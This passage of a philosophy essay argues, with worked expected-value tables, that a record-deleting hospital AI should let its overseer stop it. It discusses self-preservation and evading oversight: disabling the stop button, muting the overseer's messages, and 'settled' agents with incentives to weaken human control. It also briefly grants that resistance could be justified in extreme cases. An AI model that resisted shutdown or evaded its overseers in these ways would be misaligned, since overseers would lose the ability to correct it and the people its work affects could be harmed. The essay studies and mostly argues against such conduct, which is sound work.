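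*Moral Combat* (Moore and Hurd, 2020) is named for conflicts in which one person is right to do what another is right to prevent. Moore and Hurd think a morality that allowed such conflicts would be unfair to us collectively, because somebody would have to fail however good everybody's intentions were. A morality of contradictory duties would be unfair to each of us individually in the same way. They go through the likely examples and conclude that none is a real case of moral combat. In ordinary self-defence, for instance, the attacker may not attack, the victim may use force to prevent the attack, and the attacker may not resist that force.

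Hurd and Moore disagree about innocent aggressors, such as an actor about to fire a gun that he believes contains blanks. Hurd holds that the person in front of the gun may not shoot him, though we might excuse her if she did. Moore holds that she may shoot him, because he has disturbed the status quo, and that he may not stop her. On both views, only one of the two people in the example is in the right. Moore's reasoning applies readily to the AI, since the records were safe until it started deleting them. Hurd's restriction concerns killing, and presumably wouldn't forbid pausing a program.

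The correspondence thesis counts against perspectivism because it implies that if the overseer is justified in stopping the deletion, the AI has at most an excuse, however good its evidence.

A perspectivist can reply that "justified" always means justified given somebody's information. Given what the overseer knows, the AI should leave the records alone and the overseer should make sure that it does. Given what the AI knows, deleting them is reasonable and there is no need to stop it. Neither body of information supports both the deletion and the stop. This reply is attractive partly because telling the AI about the backups would end the conflict. Sharing information doesn't resolve every conflict. In an ancient example that Moore and Hurd adapt, two shipwrecked mothers fight over a plank that can hold only one of their children, and they would still have reason to fight if each knew everything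 the other knows.

Other philosophers accept that permissions can conflict. Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal theorist, held that my permission to do something means only that you have no right that I refrain. It doesn't oblige you to let me do it. If one dessert is left at a buffet, two people may both reach for it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. Moore and Hurd accept this in cases like the dessert, but they think that in serious matters a permission to act either is itself a duty or comes with a duty on others not to interfere.

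On Hohfeld's analysis, "I may do this" does not imply "you may not stop me". So even if the AI may delete the batch, given its evidence, the overseer need not let it unless some further argument shows otherwise. It is hard to see what that argument would be, since the storage belongs to the hospital and the AI loses nothing of its own if the clutter stays.

Their different roles don't seem to make it right both for the overseer to stop the AI and for the AI to resist, even if the AI's job is to clean and the overseer's is to watch. *Friendly Combat Over Moral Combat* (Hurd 2020) answers critics who defend such conflicts by appeal to roles. Some of these critics allow people to look past the usual expectations of a role to its purpose, as when a judge departs from the letter of the law to do justice in a particular case. Hurd replies that the purpose then provides the whole justification,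 and that it isn't peculiar to the role. She also rejects the stronger view that a role excludes all other moral considerations. In the hospital's case, losing patients' histories is not part of the cleaning role's purpose.

### The bombers and the villagers

McMahan discusses a conflict in which, unlike in the cases above, everyone involved knows all the facts. Five airmen in a just war are about to bomb a military target. The raid will save 100 innocent civilians, but the explosion will throw debris across a border and kill the five inhabitants of a village in a neutral country. The villagers have an anti-aircraft weapon, and the question is whether they may shoot down the plane.

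Most people McMahan has discussed the case with think the villagers may shoot. He once agreed, and thought the bombers might then be permitted to kill the villagers in return. He now believes the villagers may not shoot, though he doesn't consider his arguments decisive. The facts morally justify the bombers' action, and he thinks such a justification exempts them from liability. He also doubts that the villagers can appeal to a special permission to defend themselves, because the same permission would let people kill innocent bystanders who block an escape route.

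Suppose instead that the villagers can jam the plane's bomb doors by remote control, without injuring anyone on board. McMahan tentatively concludes that they may do this, even though the 100 civilians will then die. The villagers don't have to give up their lives for strangers, and preventing a rescue is less serious than killing. But a neutral third party may not jam the doors, and might even be permitted to stop the villagers from doing so, if it can be done without killing them.

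If McMahan is right, the correspondence thesis is false, because the villagers may block something the bombers are justified in doing. He also thinks two prisoners may each be justified in trying to kill the other if their guards will otherwise kill both. Moore and Hurd deny that conscripted gladiators may kill one another.

These cases do little to justify an AI in resisting its overseer. The bombers are justified by the facts, while the maintenance agent is justified only by its evidence, which on McMahan's view does not protect it from liability. The villagers and the prisoners are also trying to save their own lives, whereas the maintenance agent has nothing of its own at stake and values the outcomes exactly as the overseer does. As Moore and Hurd point out, if outcomes are all that matters and everyone judges them impartially, one person can't be right to bring about what another is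 right to prevent.

The remaining conflicts are due to ignorance. McMahan grants that two people can easily each be permitted, relative to their own evidence, to attack the other, since each need only reasonably believe that the other is about to do her an unjustified harm. But the maintenance agent's evidence suggests only that the deletion is probably useful, not that the overseer would wrong anybody by preventing it.

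### The unsafe bridge

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that an official, or anyone else, knows to be unsafe. Mill says that if there is no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

Like the man on the bridge, the maintenance agent has a sensible plan but lacks one fact, and stopping it serves its own purposes. It aims to clear out duplicates without losing anyone's history, so it seems to have no grounds to object to being stopped.

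Mill adds that when harm is possible but not certain, we should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think. His reason is that only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. An overseer who merely suspects a backup failure may do more than warn the maintenance agent, because the agent is risking other people's medical records, while Mill's man is risking his own life. The agent has no special standing to decide that the risk to those records is worthwhile.

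The argument also depends on the AI having decent aims. If an agent wanted nothing but an empty disk, stopping it would only frustrate that aim. The overseer could still stop it for the patients' sake, but could not also claim that the agent really wanted to be stopped.

Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, goes further than Mill. She argues that when we can stop an unjustified attack without disabling the attacker, we have a duty *to the attacker* to do so, though other considerations can outweigh it. In one of her cases, Ali could fend off Bo without seriously hurting him but lets him kill her because she is suicidal. Brownlee thinks Ali fails Bo, because a person's wellbeing depends partly on not doing terrible things, and Bo will probably live with horror at what he did and may serve a long prison sentence. She holds that the duty exists even if Bo is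 credibly mistaken, for instance if he wanders onto the set of a western and believes Ali's gun is real. When only disabling or lethal force would work, the duty no longer applies, but Ali may still defend herself partly for Bo's sake.

Although pausing a program is much milder than using disabling force, Brownlee's argument applies more convincingly to the people behind the maintenance agent than to the agent itself. Her reasons mostly concern a being with a life that can go well or badly. The agent does not face prison, and it is far from clear that it can be horrified by what it did. The administrator who set it running on a Friday afternoon will have to live with the result, and so has good reason to be glad that somebody stopped it.

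### When the one stopped is a machine

A third party who has to kill the resident needs to be very sure that the visitor is harmless, but the overseer can stop the AI with far less confidence. In the running example, cancelling is the better choice once the chance that the copies are the only ones exceeds one in six. If stopping only delays the work while somebody checks, a much smaller chance is enough.

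Mill's official may grab the man only because there is no time to warn him. With a program, though, it usually makes sense for the overseer to pause it first and explain afterwards, because a pause does so little damage if the worry turns out to be unfounded.

Defenders still shouldn't do more harm than they need to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the twin could save himself by stepping aside, he would seem to wrong the resident by killing her instead. Likewise, an overseer who can hold one command shouldn't wipe the whole agent. If the overseer did, the hospital would normally have the complaint, because it would have lost a working tool. If the agent has morally important interests of its own, it might have a complaint too, though probably not about a pause from which it resumes with its memory intact.

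The exception is when the pause itself harms people. Suppose the maintenance agent is clearing space for the system that shows emergency doctors their patients' drug allergies, and the system will crash within minutes if the deletion stops. The overseer is then like the neutral third party beside McMahan's bomb-door jammer. Stopping the agent does nothing bad to it, but other people could die. The old records are valuable, but saving them doesn't justify risking those lives, even if the overseer knows more about the records than the AI does.

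Stopping an AI sometimes creates a new danger, which is worse than failing to remove an old one. McMahan thinks you may kill a would-be murderer in self-defence even if he is a surgeon who would have saved two lives tomorrow, but not with a grenade that would also kill two bystanders. Halting a surgical robot mid-incision, or a driverless car on a level crossing, is more like throwing the grenade. A sensible stop control for such machines would bring them to a safe state before halting them.

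In extreme cases, resistance could be justified too. McMahan imagines a member of a terrorist group who has decided to disarm the group's bomb tonight, but is about to commit an unrelated murder when a police sniper takes aim at him. He is liable to be shot, but he may still kill the sniper if hundreds of people will die unless he survives to reach the bomb. An AI could in principle have a similar justification for resisting a pause, but only if the disaster it meant to prevent were real.

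### Whom resistance wrongs

Return to the ordinary case, in which the overseer is right about the records, the pause is harmless and the AI deletes them anyway. Assume for now that the AI can owe duties. (If it can't, the complaints below belong against whoever built or deployed an agent that resists.)

On views that base the patients' rights on the facts, the AI wrongs the patients by resisting, or at least infringes their rights. An objectivist would say that the AI breaches its duty not to destroy the only copies and also stops the only person who could save them. On Bruno's view, a patient who knew what was happening could demand that the AI leave her file alone, even though its ignorance is innocent. If the AI resists when the overseer presses the button on her behalf, it obstructs the enforcement of a right she still has.

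Zimmerman's account, on which rights depend on the evidence, can give a different answer. If deleting the batch respected the patients' rights before the stop, and the AI learned nothing from the stop, then continuing respects them too. But this applies only to an AI that continues with one batch. An AI that disables the button also removes the protection for every later batch, and over many batches it is very likely to destroy some data that has no other copy. The AI can infer this from its own evidence, so disabling the button to free some storage space is hard to defend even on Zimmerman's account.

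On Moore and Hurd's view, resistance wrongs the overseer as well as the patients, because the overseer's permission to stop the deletion comes with a duty on the AI not to interfere. If the overseer has only a permission of Hohfeld's kind, resistance wrongs the patients alone, unless the AI does something to the overseer that would be wrong anyway, such as lying about the progress of the deletion or locking them out of their account. On McMahan's view, even harmless resistance by a liable agent is wrong in most cases. The overseer has done nothing to become liable, so an AI that injured them to keep going would plainly wrong them.

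On the culpability account, an AI that isn't to blame isn't liable, so the overseer would have to justify the pause as a lesser evil. Some philosophers allow people to resist lesser-evil harms in defence of their rights. But this would apply to the AI only if the pause infringed one of its rights, and none of these accounts gives it such a right.

We could conclude that resistance wrongs nobody only if we judged the patients' rights entirely by the AI's evidence, treated the overseer's permission as a bare one, and assumed that the AI resists harmlessly and leaves the button working for next time. If the overseer is mistaken and the records really are duplicates, the patients lose nothing when the AI carries on. Only the overseer could then complain, and the complaint would be justified only if the overseer had the authority to settle the matter even when wrong, or if the AI had mistreated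 them in some other way.

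## What an interruption tells the AI

So far, we have assumed that the AI learns nothing from being stopped. This let us consider what the overseer may do without also considering how the AI should reason, but it is unrealistic because people rarely press stop buttons at random. Even if the overseer halts the deletion without explanation, the AI should at least suspect that they have seen something it hasn't.

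This matters most to perspectivists, who think the AI's evidence determines whether it may delete the records. If the stop adds to that evidence, the AI may lose the permission it had before. Objectivists have less to revise, because they think the AI never had permission and the stop only helps it find that out.

### Thomson's bystander

In the earlier example, Billy is about to flip a hall switch that will burn his neighbour Alice. If a bystander who knew this shouted, "You ought not to do that!", she would seem to be right. But when she shouted, nothing in Billy's evidence would count against flipping the switch, so perspectivism seems to imply that her claim would be false.

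Thomson used cases of this kind against perspectivism. *Actions, beliefs, and consequences* (1998), which defends perspectivism, treats them as the main argument against it. It grants that what the bystander says seems true but argues that perspectivism is consistent with this.

It is hard to explain how. One suggestion is that the bystander is describing what will be true once Billy has heard her, much as we tell a driver "you want to go left at the light" before the driver wants to. Kiesewetter calls this a confession of failure, because it means her statement is false when she makes it.

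Another suggestion is that she means "ought" relative to her own evidence, while Billy means it relative to his. But then they would be answering different questions, so they wouldn't disagree, and she would have no reason to say she was wrong. Yet when Jill the doctor says "I ought to give A" and a better-informed colleague says "No, you ought to give C", they seem to disagree, and Jill may well reply that she was wrong.

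Zimmerman at first took a third view, that the colleague says something untrue but is morally justified in saying it. Kiesewetter objects that Jill would regard the advice as correct, not as a well-meant lie.

### When the evidence counts

Kiesewetter's own solution is that what Jill ought to do this afternoon depends on the evidence she will have then, when she has to choose a drug. Her colleague can therefore truly say this morning, "You ought to give C," because by the afternoon Jill will know that C is the cure. The view also makes sense of what Jill might think on her own. If she knows that other people in the room know which drug is the cure, she should admit that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than conclude that she ought to give A.

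Kiesewetter accepts that this makes the advice true only if Jill can hear it and has no good reason to distrust her colleague. Otherwise, she ought to give A. If she distrusts the colleague for no good reason, she still ought to give C, because her available evidence includes whatever she would conclude by reasoning properly. By the same standard, an AI that is told to stop and has no good reason to doubt the instruction loses its permission to delete the records, even if it dismisses the instruction.

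If only the evidence at the time of action counts, an agent could make its decisions easier by never looking for more evidence, or even by destroying some. For example, an AI could mute the overseer's messages before starting a risky job. Kiesewetter closes this loophole by making what an agent ought to do later depend on the evidence it would have by then if it had looked for evidence as it ought to. Muting the overseer therefore gains the AI nothing if it ought to have kept listening.

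The standard is less demanding than "the best evidence anyone could have found". In Kiesewetter's example, Jill's evidence suggests searching the medical journals, but they contain nothing useful. A former colleague discovered the answer days ago, but Jill has no reason to call that person in particular, so she still ought to give A.

Suppose the maintenance agent plans to delete the records at noon, and at 11:55 the overseer tells it to stop. If the agent ought to ask why, and the overseer would answer, then it is already true at 11:55 that the agent ought not to delete them at noon. The agent doesn't yet know that these are the only copies, but it would find out before noon if it asked, as it should. So a perspectivist can agree with an overseer who says "it ought not to do that", as long as being told to stop gives the agent sufficient reason to ask.

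### The voice on the intercom

Bruno describes a case in which a demand does this. Rayan's twin has again tricked Sam into thinking that he may read Rayan's diary, but this time Rayan is watching her room through a security camera. As Sam opens the drawer, she says over the intercom that she has a right that he not read the diary and that he must stop at once. Sam is baffled, since as far as he knows she has just given him permission. Even so, Bruno thinks Sam must find out more before he goes on, because his evidence no longer clearly supports reading the diary.

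Sam had no reason to stop until Rayan told him to, so her demand seems to create the reason that makes it legitimate. If creating that reason were enough, anyone could make any demand legitimate by making it.

Bruno replies that the demand is legitimate only because Sam could discover further evidence, for instance by phoning Rayan, that would show he ought to leave the diary alone. Bruno contrasts this with Sam picking up a copy of *Vogue* that contains a juicy story about Rayan's appearance on a reality show. Rayan again tells him over the intercom to stop, on grounds of privacy. Sam might be startled into briefly putting the magazine down. But if he looked into it and thought it through, he would realise that people have no right to stop others reading about their voluntary television appearances, and he could go back to reading.

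What Sam has just heard can thus oblige him to check, but whether he must give up reading for good depends on what checking would reveal. This seems right, and it answers the bootstrapping charge, because a baseless demand can cause at most a short delay.

The intercom case is easier than the AI's in two ways, though. People can withdraw consent, so Sam would have to put the diary down even if Rayan had given permission and then changed her mind. He also hears what the objection is. The maintenance agent receives a halt signal with no explanation, and the records belong to neither it nor the overseer. Leaving aside the overseer's authority, the signal gives the agent a reason to stop only if it raises the probability that continuing would do harm.

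### The arithmetic of an unexplained stop

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a method for interpreting a signal this sparse. It treats switching a robot off as a choice between letting it finish what it was doing and having it stay where it was. Pressing the off button therefore suggests that finishing would have been worse. People make mistakes, so the method assumes only that the odds of pressing the button grow exponentially with how much better stopping would be.

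The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is unsure what the person wants, whereas the maintenance agent is unsure about the facts. But because the agent and the overseer value the outcomes the same way, the agent can infer the state of the records from the stop, just as the robot can infer what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* also notes that a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact the person had.

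Suppose the overseer stops 95 percent of harmful deletions and 5 percent of harmless ones. In 1,000 batches like this one, we would expect the following.

| | Only copies | Duplicates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches the AI is about to delete | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Batches the overseer stops | 95 | 45 | 140 |

Once the stop arrives, the agent knows its batch is one of the 140. Of these, 95 are sole copies, so the probability of harm rises from 10 percent to 95/140, or about 68 percent. The value of going ahead falls from +4 to 0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 50, or about −31.

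That also changes the verdict under Zimmerman's evidence-based account of rights. If an AI has reason to think the patients' only records are probably at stake, it wrongs the patients by carrying on, because a little extra storage does not justify that risk.

The overseer doesn't need to be nearly this reliable. As before, deleting the records is worthwhile only while duplicates are more than five times as likely as only copies. Before the stop, duplicates are nine times as likely. The stop therefore tips the balance if it is more than 9/5, or 1.8, times as likely when the deletion is harmful as when it is harmless. In the example it is 19 times as likely. An overseer who caught 90 percent of harmful deletions but also interrupted half of the harmless ones would be exactly at the break-even point. Such an overseer would be infuriating to work with, and yet a single unexplained stop from them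 would wipe out the whole expected gain. (Real overseers' error rates, and the AI's mistakes about them, raise further problems.)

The break-even point rises with the AI's initial confidence. If the agent had started out 99 percent sure that the records were duplicates, the stop would have to be 19.8 times as likely in the harmful case as in the harmless one. For the overseer who stops 95 percent of harmful deletions and 5 percent of harmless ones, the ratio is only 19, so going ahead would still have a slightly positive expected value. This is uncomfortable because we would especially like to be able to stop an AI that is wrongly confident.

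The AI can also learn from an overseer's choice to press the stop button rather than respond in some other way. If a person could have corrected a robot or told it what to do but switched it off instead, Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot should infer that switching it off was more suitable. An overseer who could have typed "skip the 2019 folder" but stopped the whole job may think that the whole job is a mistake. They may also have had no time to type. If the button is their only control, the AI can't infer anything from their using it rather than another.

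### Stops that carry less information

All of this holds only if the overseer's decision depends on the state of the records. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this dependence distinguishes an off switch from a random failure such as a lightning strike. A power cut also halts the deletion, but it is equally likely whatever the batch contains, so when the power comes back, the agent has no new reason to leave the records alone.

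People sometimes interrupt an AI for reasons unrelated to whether its next step is a mistake. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code. In 32 percent of cases, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 14 percent, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed their requirements. Someone who loses patience with a slow agent would probably have stopped it whether or not its next step was a mistake.

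An overseer might also stop the agent as a matter of routine. They might halt every job at five on Fridays, or hold any job that touches patient records until they have read the request behind it. They would have stopped the deletion of duplicates whether or not it was a mistake, so the agent learns nothing about this batch from being stopped.

But the agent often can't tell which sort of stop it has received, so it has to average over the possibilities. Suppose there is an even chance that the overseer stopped it for some unrelated reason without looking at the records. The probability of harm is then halfway between 10 and 68 percent, or about 39 percent, and going ahead with the deletion still has an expected value of about −13. The agent would have to be roughly 88 percent sure that the stop had nothing to do with the records before deletion became worthwhile again.

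Overseers may also stop an AI because of evidence it already has, in which case the stop gives it less new information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with a sprinkler that tends to run at night. If we know it is night, we should think the pavement is more likely to be slippery, but once we know whether the sprinkler is on, the time of day adds nothing. Similarly, an expert's opinion suggests that there is evidence we haven't seen, and it becomes much less informative once we have seen it.

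Suppose the overseer stopped the deletion because of an old log entry about a failed backup. The agent had already read that entry and a later one recording the repair. If it knew this was the overseer's only reason, it could keep its original estimate of 10 percent. But the overseer hasn't explained the stop, and an agent bent on finishing will find it convenient to assume that the overseer is relying on evidence the agent has already considered. Even when both have seen the same evidence, the agent can learn from the stop, because the overseer may have noticed that the agent misread the log.

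### Pausing and giving up

At a 68 percent probability of harm, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that the records are clutter. Abandoning the job for good would be wasteful if a short message could settle the matter. Suppose asking the overseer brings a reliable answer but reduces the payoff by 0.5 because of the delay and attention it requires.

| After the unexplained stop | Expected value |
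|---|---|
| Carry on deleting | −31 |
| Abandon the deletion | 0 |
| Pause, ask, and delete only if the records are duplicates | 0.32 × 10 − 0.5 = +2.7 |

With these numbers, pausing to ask is better than carrying on whenever the probability of harm is above 1 percent, and better than abandoning the job until that probability passes 95 percent. This resolves most of the difficult cases. The agent that was initially 99 percent sure should estimate the probability of harm at about 16 percent after the stop, which is slightly too low to give deletion a negative expected value but well above the 1 percent needed to justify asking. An agent starting from the original 10 percent risk should ask even if it thinks the stop was probably unrelated to the records, because that risk is already above the threshold.

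On these figures, asking would have been worthwhile before the stop too, but the agent had no particular reason then to think anyone could answer reliably. The stop suggests that somebody is paying attention and may know more. The agent is then in the same position as Jill when she realises that other people in the room know which drug is the cure.

If the overseer has gone home and nobody answers, the agent should leave the records alone. At a 68 percent probability of harm, the slow archive considered earlier would still have an expected value of about +1.9, but only if the overseer objected just to the deletion. They may have stopped the job because every transfer that morning had corrupted files, in which case moving the records would ruin them too. An agent that responds to a stop by looking for another way to clear the disk may repeat the mistake the overseer was trying to prevent.

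If the overseer does answer, their explanation may be wrong, as in the variation where they don't know about the agent's fresh copy. The agent then knows why the overseer stopped it, and its evidence favours deletion again. Under this calculation, it doesn't have to wait for the overseer to agree.

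## The value-of-information argument for letting oneself be stopped

An AI that has just been stopped can treat the stop as evidence. Even before the job starts, it has a reason to want the overseer to be able to stop it. On the maintenance agent's evidence, deleting the batch is worth +4 and being stopped is worth 0. A working stop button is still worth having, because an informed overseer presses it when the deletion would do harm and otherwise leaves it alone. This argument rests on an older result about why it helps to look before choosing.

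### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good took up the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why we should prefer to act on more evidence rather than less. Good proved that people who maximise expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose, and can expect to do better if the evidence might change their choice. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had already proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

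Suppose someone has to choose an act *a* without knowing which state *s* the world is in, and u(a, s) measures how well things go if they choose that act in that state. If they choose now, they take the act with the highest expected utility:

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s) u(a, s)

If they first learn some evidence *e*, they can pick the best act for whatever they learn. Before looking, they expect this to be worth

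V(later) = Σₑ Pr(e) maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s | e) u(a, s)

Good's theorem is that V(later) ≥ V(now).

Suppose the maintenance agent can run a free scan that compares the records with those on another server. The scan reports a match for all real duplicates but, because of a bug, also for one in five sets of records that have no other copy. The table splits each act's expected value by scan result.

| | Scan reports a match | Scan reports no match | Total |
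|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = +8 | −0.08 × 50 = −4 | +4 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | +8 | 0 | +8 |

An agent that chooses now must take the same action whether or not there is a match, so the best it can do is +4. An agent that scans first can delete the records if there is a match and leave them alone if there isn't, which is worth +8.

The general proof works the same way. Let g(e, a) be the entry in the table for evidence *e* and act *a*, so that g(e, a) = Σₛ Pr(s) Pr(e | s) u(a, s). By Bayes's theorem, Pr(e) Pr(s | e) = Pr(s) Pr(e | s), so V(later) is the sum of the best entries in each column, Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a). V(now) is the best row total, maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a). Call the act with the best row total a\*. In every column, the best entry is at least as large as the entry for a\*, so V(later) is at least as large as V(now). It is larger if some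 other act beats a\* in at least one column.

Checking has no value if no result would change the choice. A scan of file names that could at worst lower the probability of duplicates from 0.9 to 0.85 would be useless to the maintenance agent, because deletion is worthwhile at any probability above 5/6.

The theorem has several assumptions. Looking must have no drawbacks of its own, and it must not change the facts or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates how looking can change the facts with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The person choosing must also be certain that they will update their probabilities correctly and then take the best act. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the requirements as act-state independence (which act someone chooses doesn't affect how likely the states are), dynamic consistency (they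 will later choose as they now plan to) and a technical condition on probabilities that matters only when there are infinitely many possibilities. Finally, the person must be free to ignore what they learn. An AI might fail some of these conditions, but it helps to see first what follows if it meets them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an act worth some amount U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch, or switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

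| The robot's move | If the person would let it proceed | If the person would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Tell the person and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot wants whatever is best for the person, so these are the payoffs for both of them.

The maintenance agent is unsure about the records rather than about what people want, but the arithmetic is the same, because U is just a number that one side knows and the other doesn't. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that lacks "some key datum" and so does something the human "knows to be disastrous". That description fits a case where the overseer knows that these are the only copies and the agent doesn't.

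An AI can therefore have a reason to keep its off switch even when it is sure of our values. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, conclude that a robot must be uncertain about the person's utility if it is to leave the switch alone. Their robot learns someone's tastes, such as how much butter they like in a risotto, from their choices. The maintenance agent has nothing left to learn about tastes, but it is still uncertain how much good this particular deletion would do, and that uncertainty is enough to give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

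The gain from waiting, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate option:

Δ = E[value of waiting] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose the person is rational, meaning they let the robot proceed whenever U is at least 0 and switch it off whenever U is negative. Waiting then yields max{U, 0}, which is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its expected value is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ cannot be negative. This is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1.

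The second part concerns when the gain is strictly positive. Compared with acting at once, waiting gains the losses that the person prevents. Compared with switching off, it gains the benefits that the person allows. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min{Pr(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0, Pr(U > 0) × average benefit when U > 0}

If the robot thinks the act could be good or bad, both amounts are above zero, so waiting is better than either alternative.

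In the running case, a perfectly informed overseer lets the agent delete duplicates, which is worth +10, and stops it from deleting a file's only copy, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = +9, compared with +4 for deleting at once. The gain of 5 is the expected loss that the overseer prevents, 0.1 × 50. Waiting also beats the slow archive, which was worth +7.1.

The agent is 5 points worse off with the stop button unplugged, or 1.9 points worse off if it can use the archive instead. Waiting for the overseer's answer is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay loses the agent less than the relevant amount.

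This result holds even though the agent in the running case doesn't know whether the overseer has learned anything. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that they have looked into the batch. If they haven't, they have only the agent's own evidence, and a rational overseer will approve the deletion because on that evidence it is worth +4. Waiting is therefore worth 9q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 5q, which is more than 4 for any q above zero. So the agent does better by waiting as long as the overseer might be better informed and would otherwise do what the agent would have done.

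### Why confidence shrinks the gain

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking has an expected value of 18.

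Neth then makes Rob more confident. The booking is now worth between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice wants it.

| | Book at once | Ask Alice first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value between −40 and 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 8 |
| Value between −10 and 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |

Asking is still better, but only slightly. The gain is the chance that Alice refuses multiplied by the average loss her refusal avoids. In the original case, that is 0.4 × 20, or 8. When Rob is more confident, a refusal is less likely and the bookings she would refuse are less bad, so the gain is only 0.1 × 5, or 0.5.

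In the maintenance agent's case, the possible loss stays at 50 and only the probability of that loss changes. As long as the agent assigns duplicates a probability p above 5/6, the gain from waiting is 50 × (1 − p). This gain is 5 when p is 0.9, 0.5 when p is 0.99 and 0.05 when p is 0.999, and it reaches zero only when the agent is certain.

Ramsey's manuscript contains a diagram that makes this easy to see. If we plot the value of the agent's best immediate choice against p, the line is flat at 0 until p reaches 5/6, because the agent would leave the records alone, and then climbs steeply to 10. With a perfectly informed overseer, the value is a straight line from 0 to 10. The straight line is above the bent one except at the two ends, where the agent already knows the answer. The gap is widest at the bend, where the agent is indifferent between deleting the records and leaving them.

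A gain that is always positive may still be too small to matter. At p = 0.99, a delay that lowers the payoff by 0.5 cancels it. A more worrying problem is that the agent calculates the gain from its own confidence. If it is 99.9 percent sure that the records are duplicates, and wrong, it values the button at 0.05 when pressing it would prevent a loss of 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out a plan worth proposing. A designer needs an agent that is as uncertain as its evidence warrants, which is much harder to build than one that is just very uncertain.

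### Stops that strike like lightning

The gain also disappears if the agent thinks that stops are unrelated to whether it is making a mistake. Suppose power cuts interrupt one deletion in ten, whatever the batch contains. A deletion exposed to power cuts is worth 0.9 × 4 = +3.6, so the agent would give up 0.4 to be rid of them. A perfectly informed overseer also interrupts one deletion in ten, but only the ones that would have destroyed something, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 5 to keep that overseer.

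Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, a robot gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision if that decision is independent of U, the utility of the robot's proposed act. The value of waiting is then a weighted average of E[U], the expected value of acting, and 0, the value of being stopped, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. If the robot expects the act to do good, and there is any chance of a random stop, it does better to disable the switch.

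A random stop harms the agent because a program can't ignore a power cut the way people can ignore worthless evidence, which Good's theorem implies is merely useless. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that even free information can have negative value for decision-makers who work with a range of probabilities rather than a single one, if they are forced to act on it.

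An agent that defers to an overseer accepts a similar restriction, because the overseer's decision settles the matter whether or not the agent finds it convincing. So Good's theorem alone does not show that the agent should defer. The off-switch game also assumes that the overseer will decide as the agent would if it knew what the overseer knows. (Real overseers sometimes press the wrong button, and sometimes the agent knows something they don't. Either can reverse the result.)

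*The Veto Variable* examines AI systems that regard every human override as something like a power cut. It calls an agent *settled* if the agent expects neither to learn anything from overrides nor to have its errors caught by them. For such an agent, the expected loss from oversight is the probability of an override multiplied by the loss if one occurs. In the power-cut example, that is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The paper argues that a settled agent has some incentive to weaken human control whenever overrides would on average set back its goal, unless that goal itself requires people to exist and do well. If the agent has no acceptable way to weaken control, it still expects this loss but cannot usefully act to avoid it.

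But the paper also grants that this cost can become a benefit, even for an agent that is completely certain of its goal. Such an agent can still expect to make mistakes in pursuing the goal, and expect people to catch some of them. The maintenance agent, for example, has no doubts about what the hospital wants, but it knows that one in ten batches like this one is not what it appears to be from the logs. For this agent, a perfectly informed overseer has a "cost" of −5, which is a benefit of 5.

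*The Veto Variable* conjectures that settled agents are the default, partly because current training methods don't make an AI uncertain about its objective. That is some reason to expect AI systems to have fixed goals, but a much weaker reason to expect them to think they never misread a log. The paper acknowledges that training with human feedback consists of people catching a model's errors, and that nobody yet has evidence on whether AI systems are settled about their own competence. In any case, an AI that can follow the argument would need a reason to keep assuming that its overseers will never catch a mistake.

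### Trusting someone else to decide

So far the overseer has known exactly what the records are, but the agent can also have a reason to defer to an overseer who is less certain.

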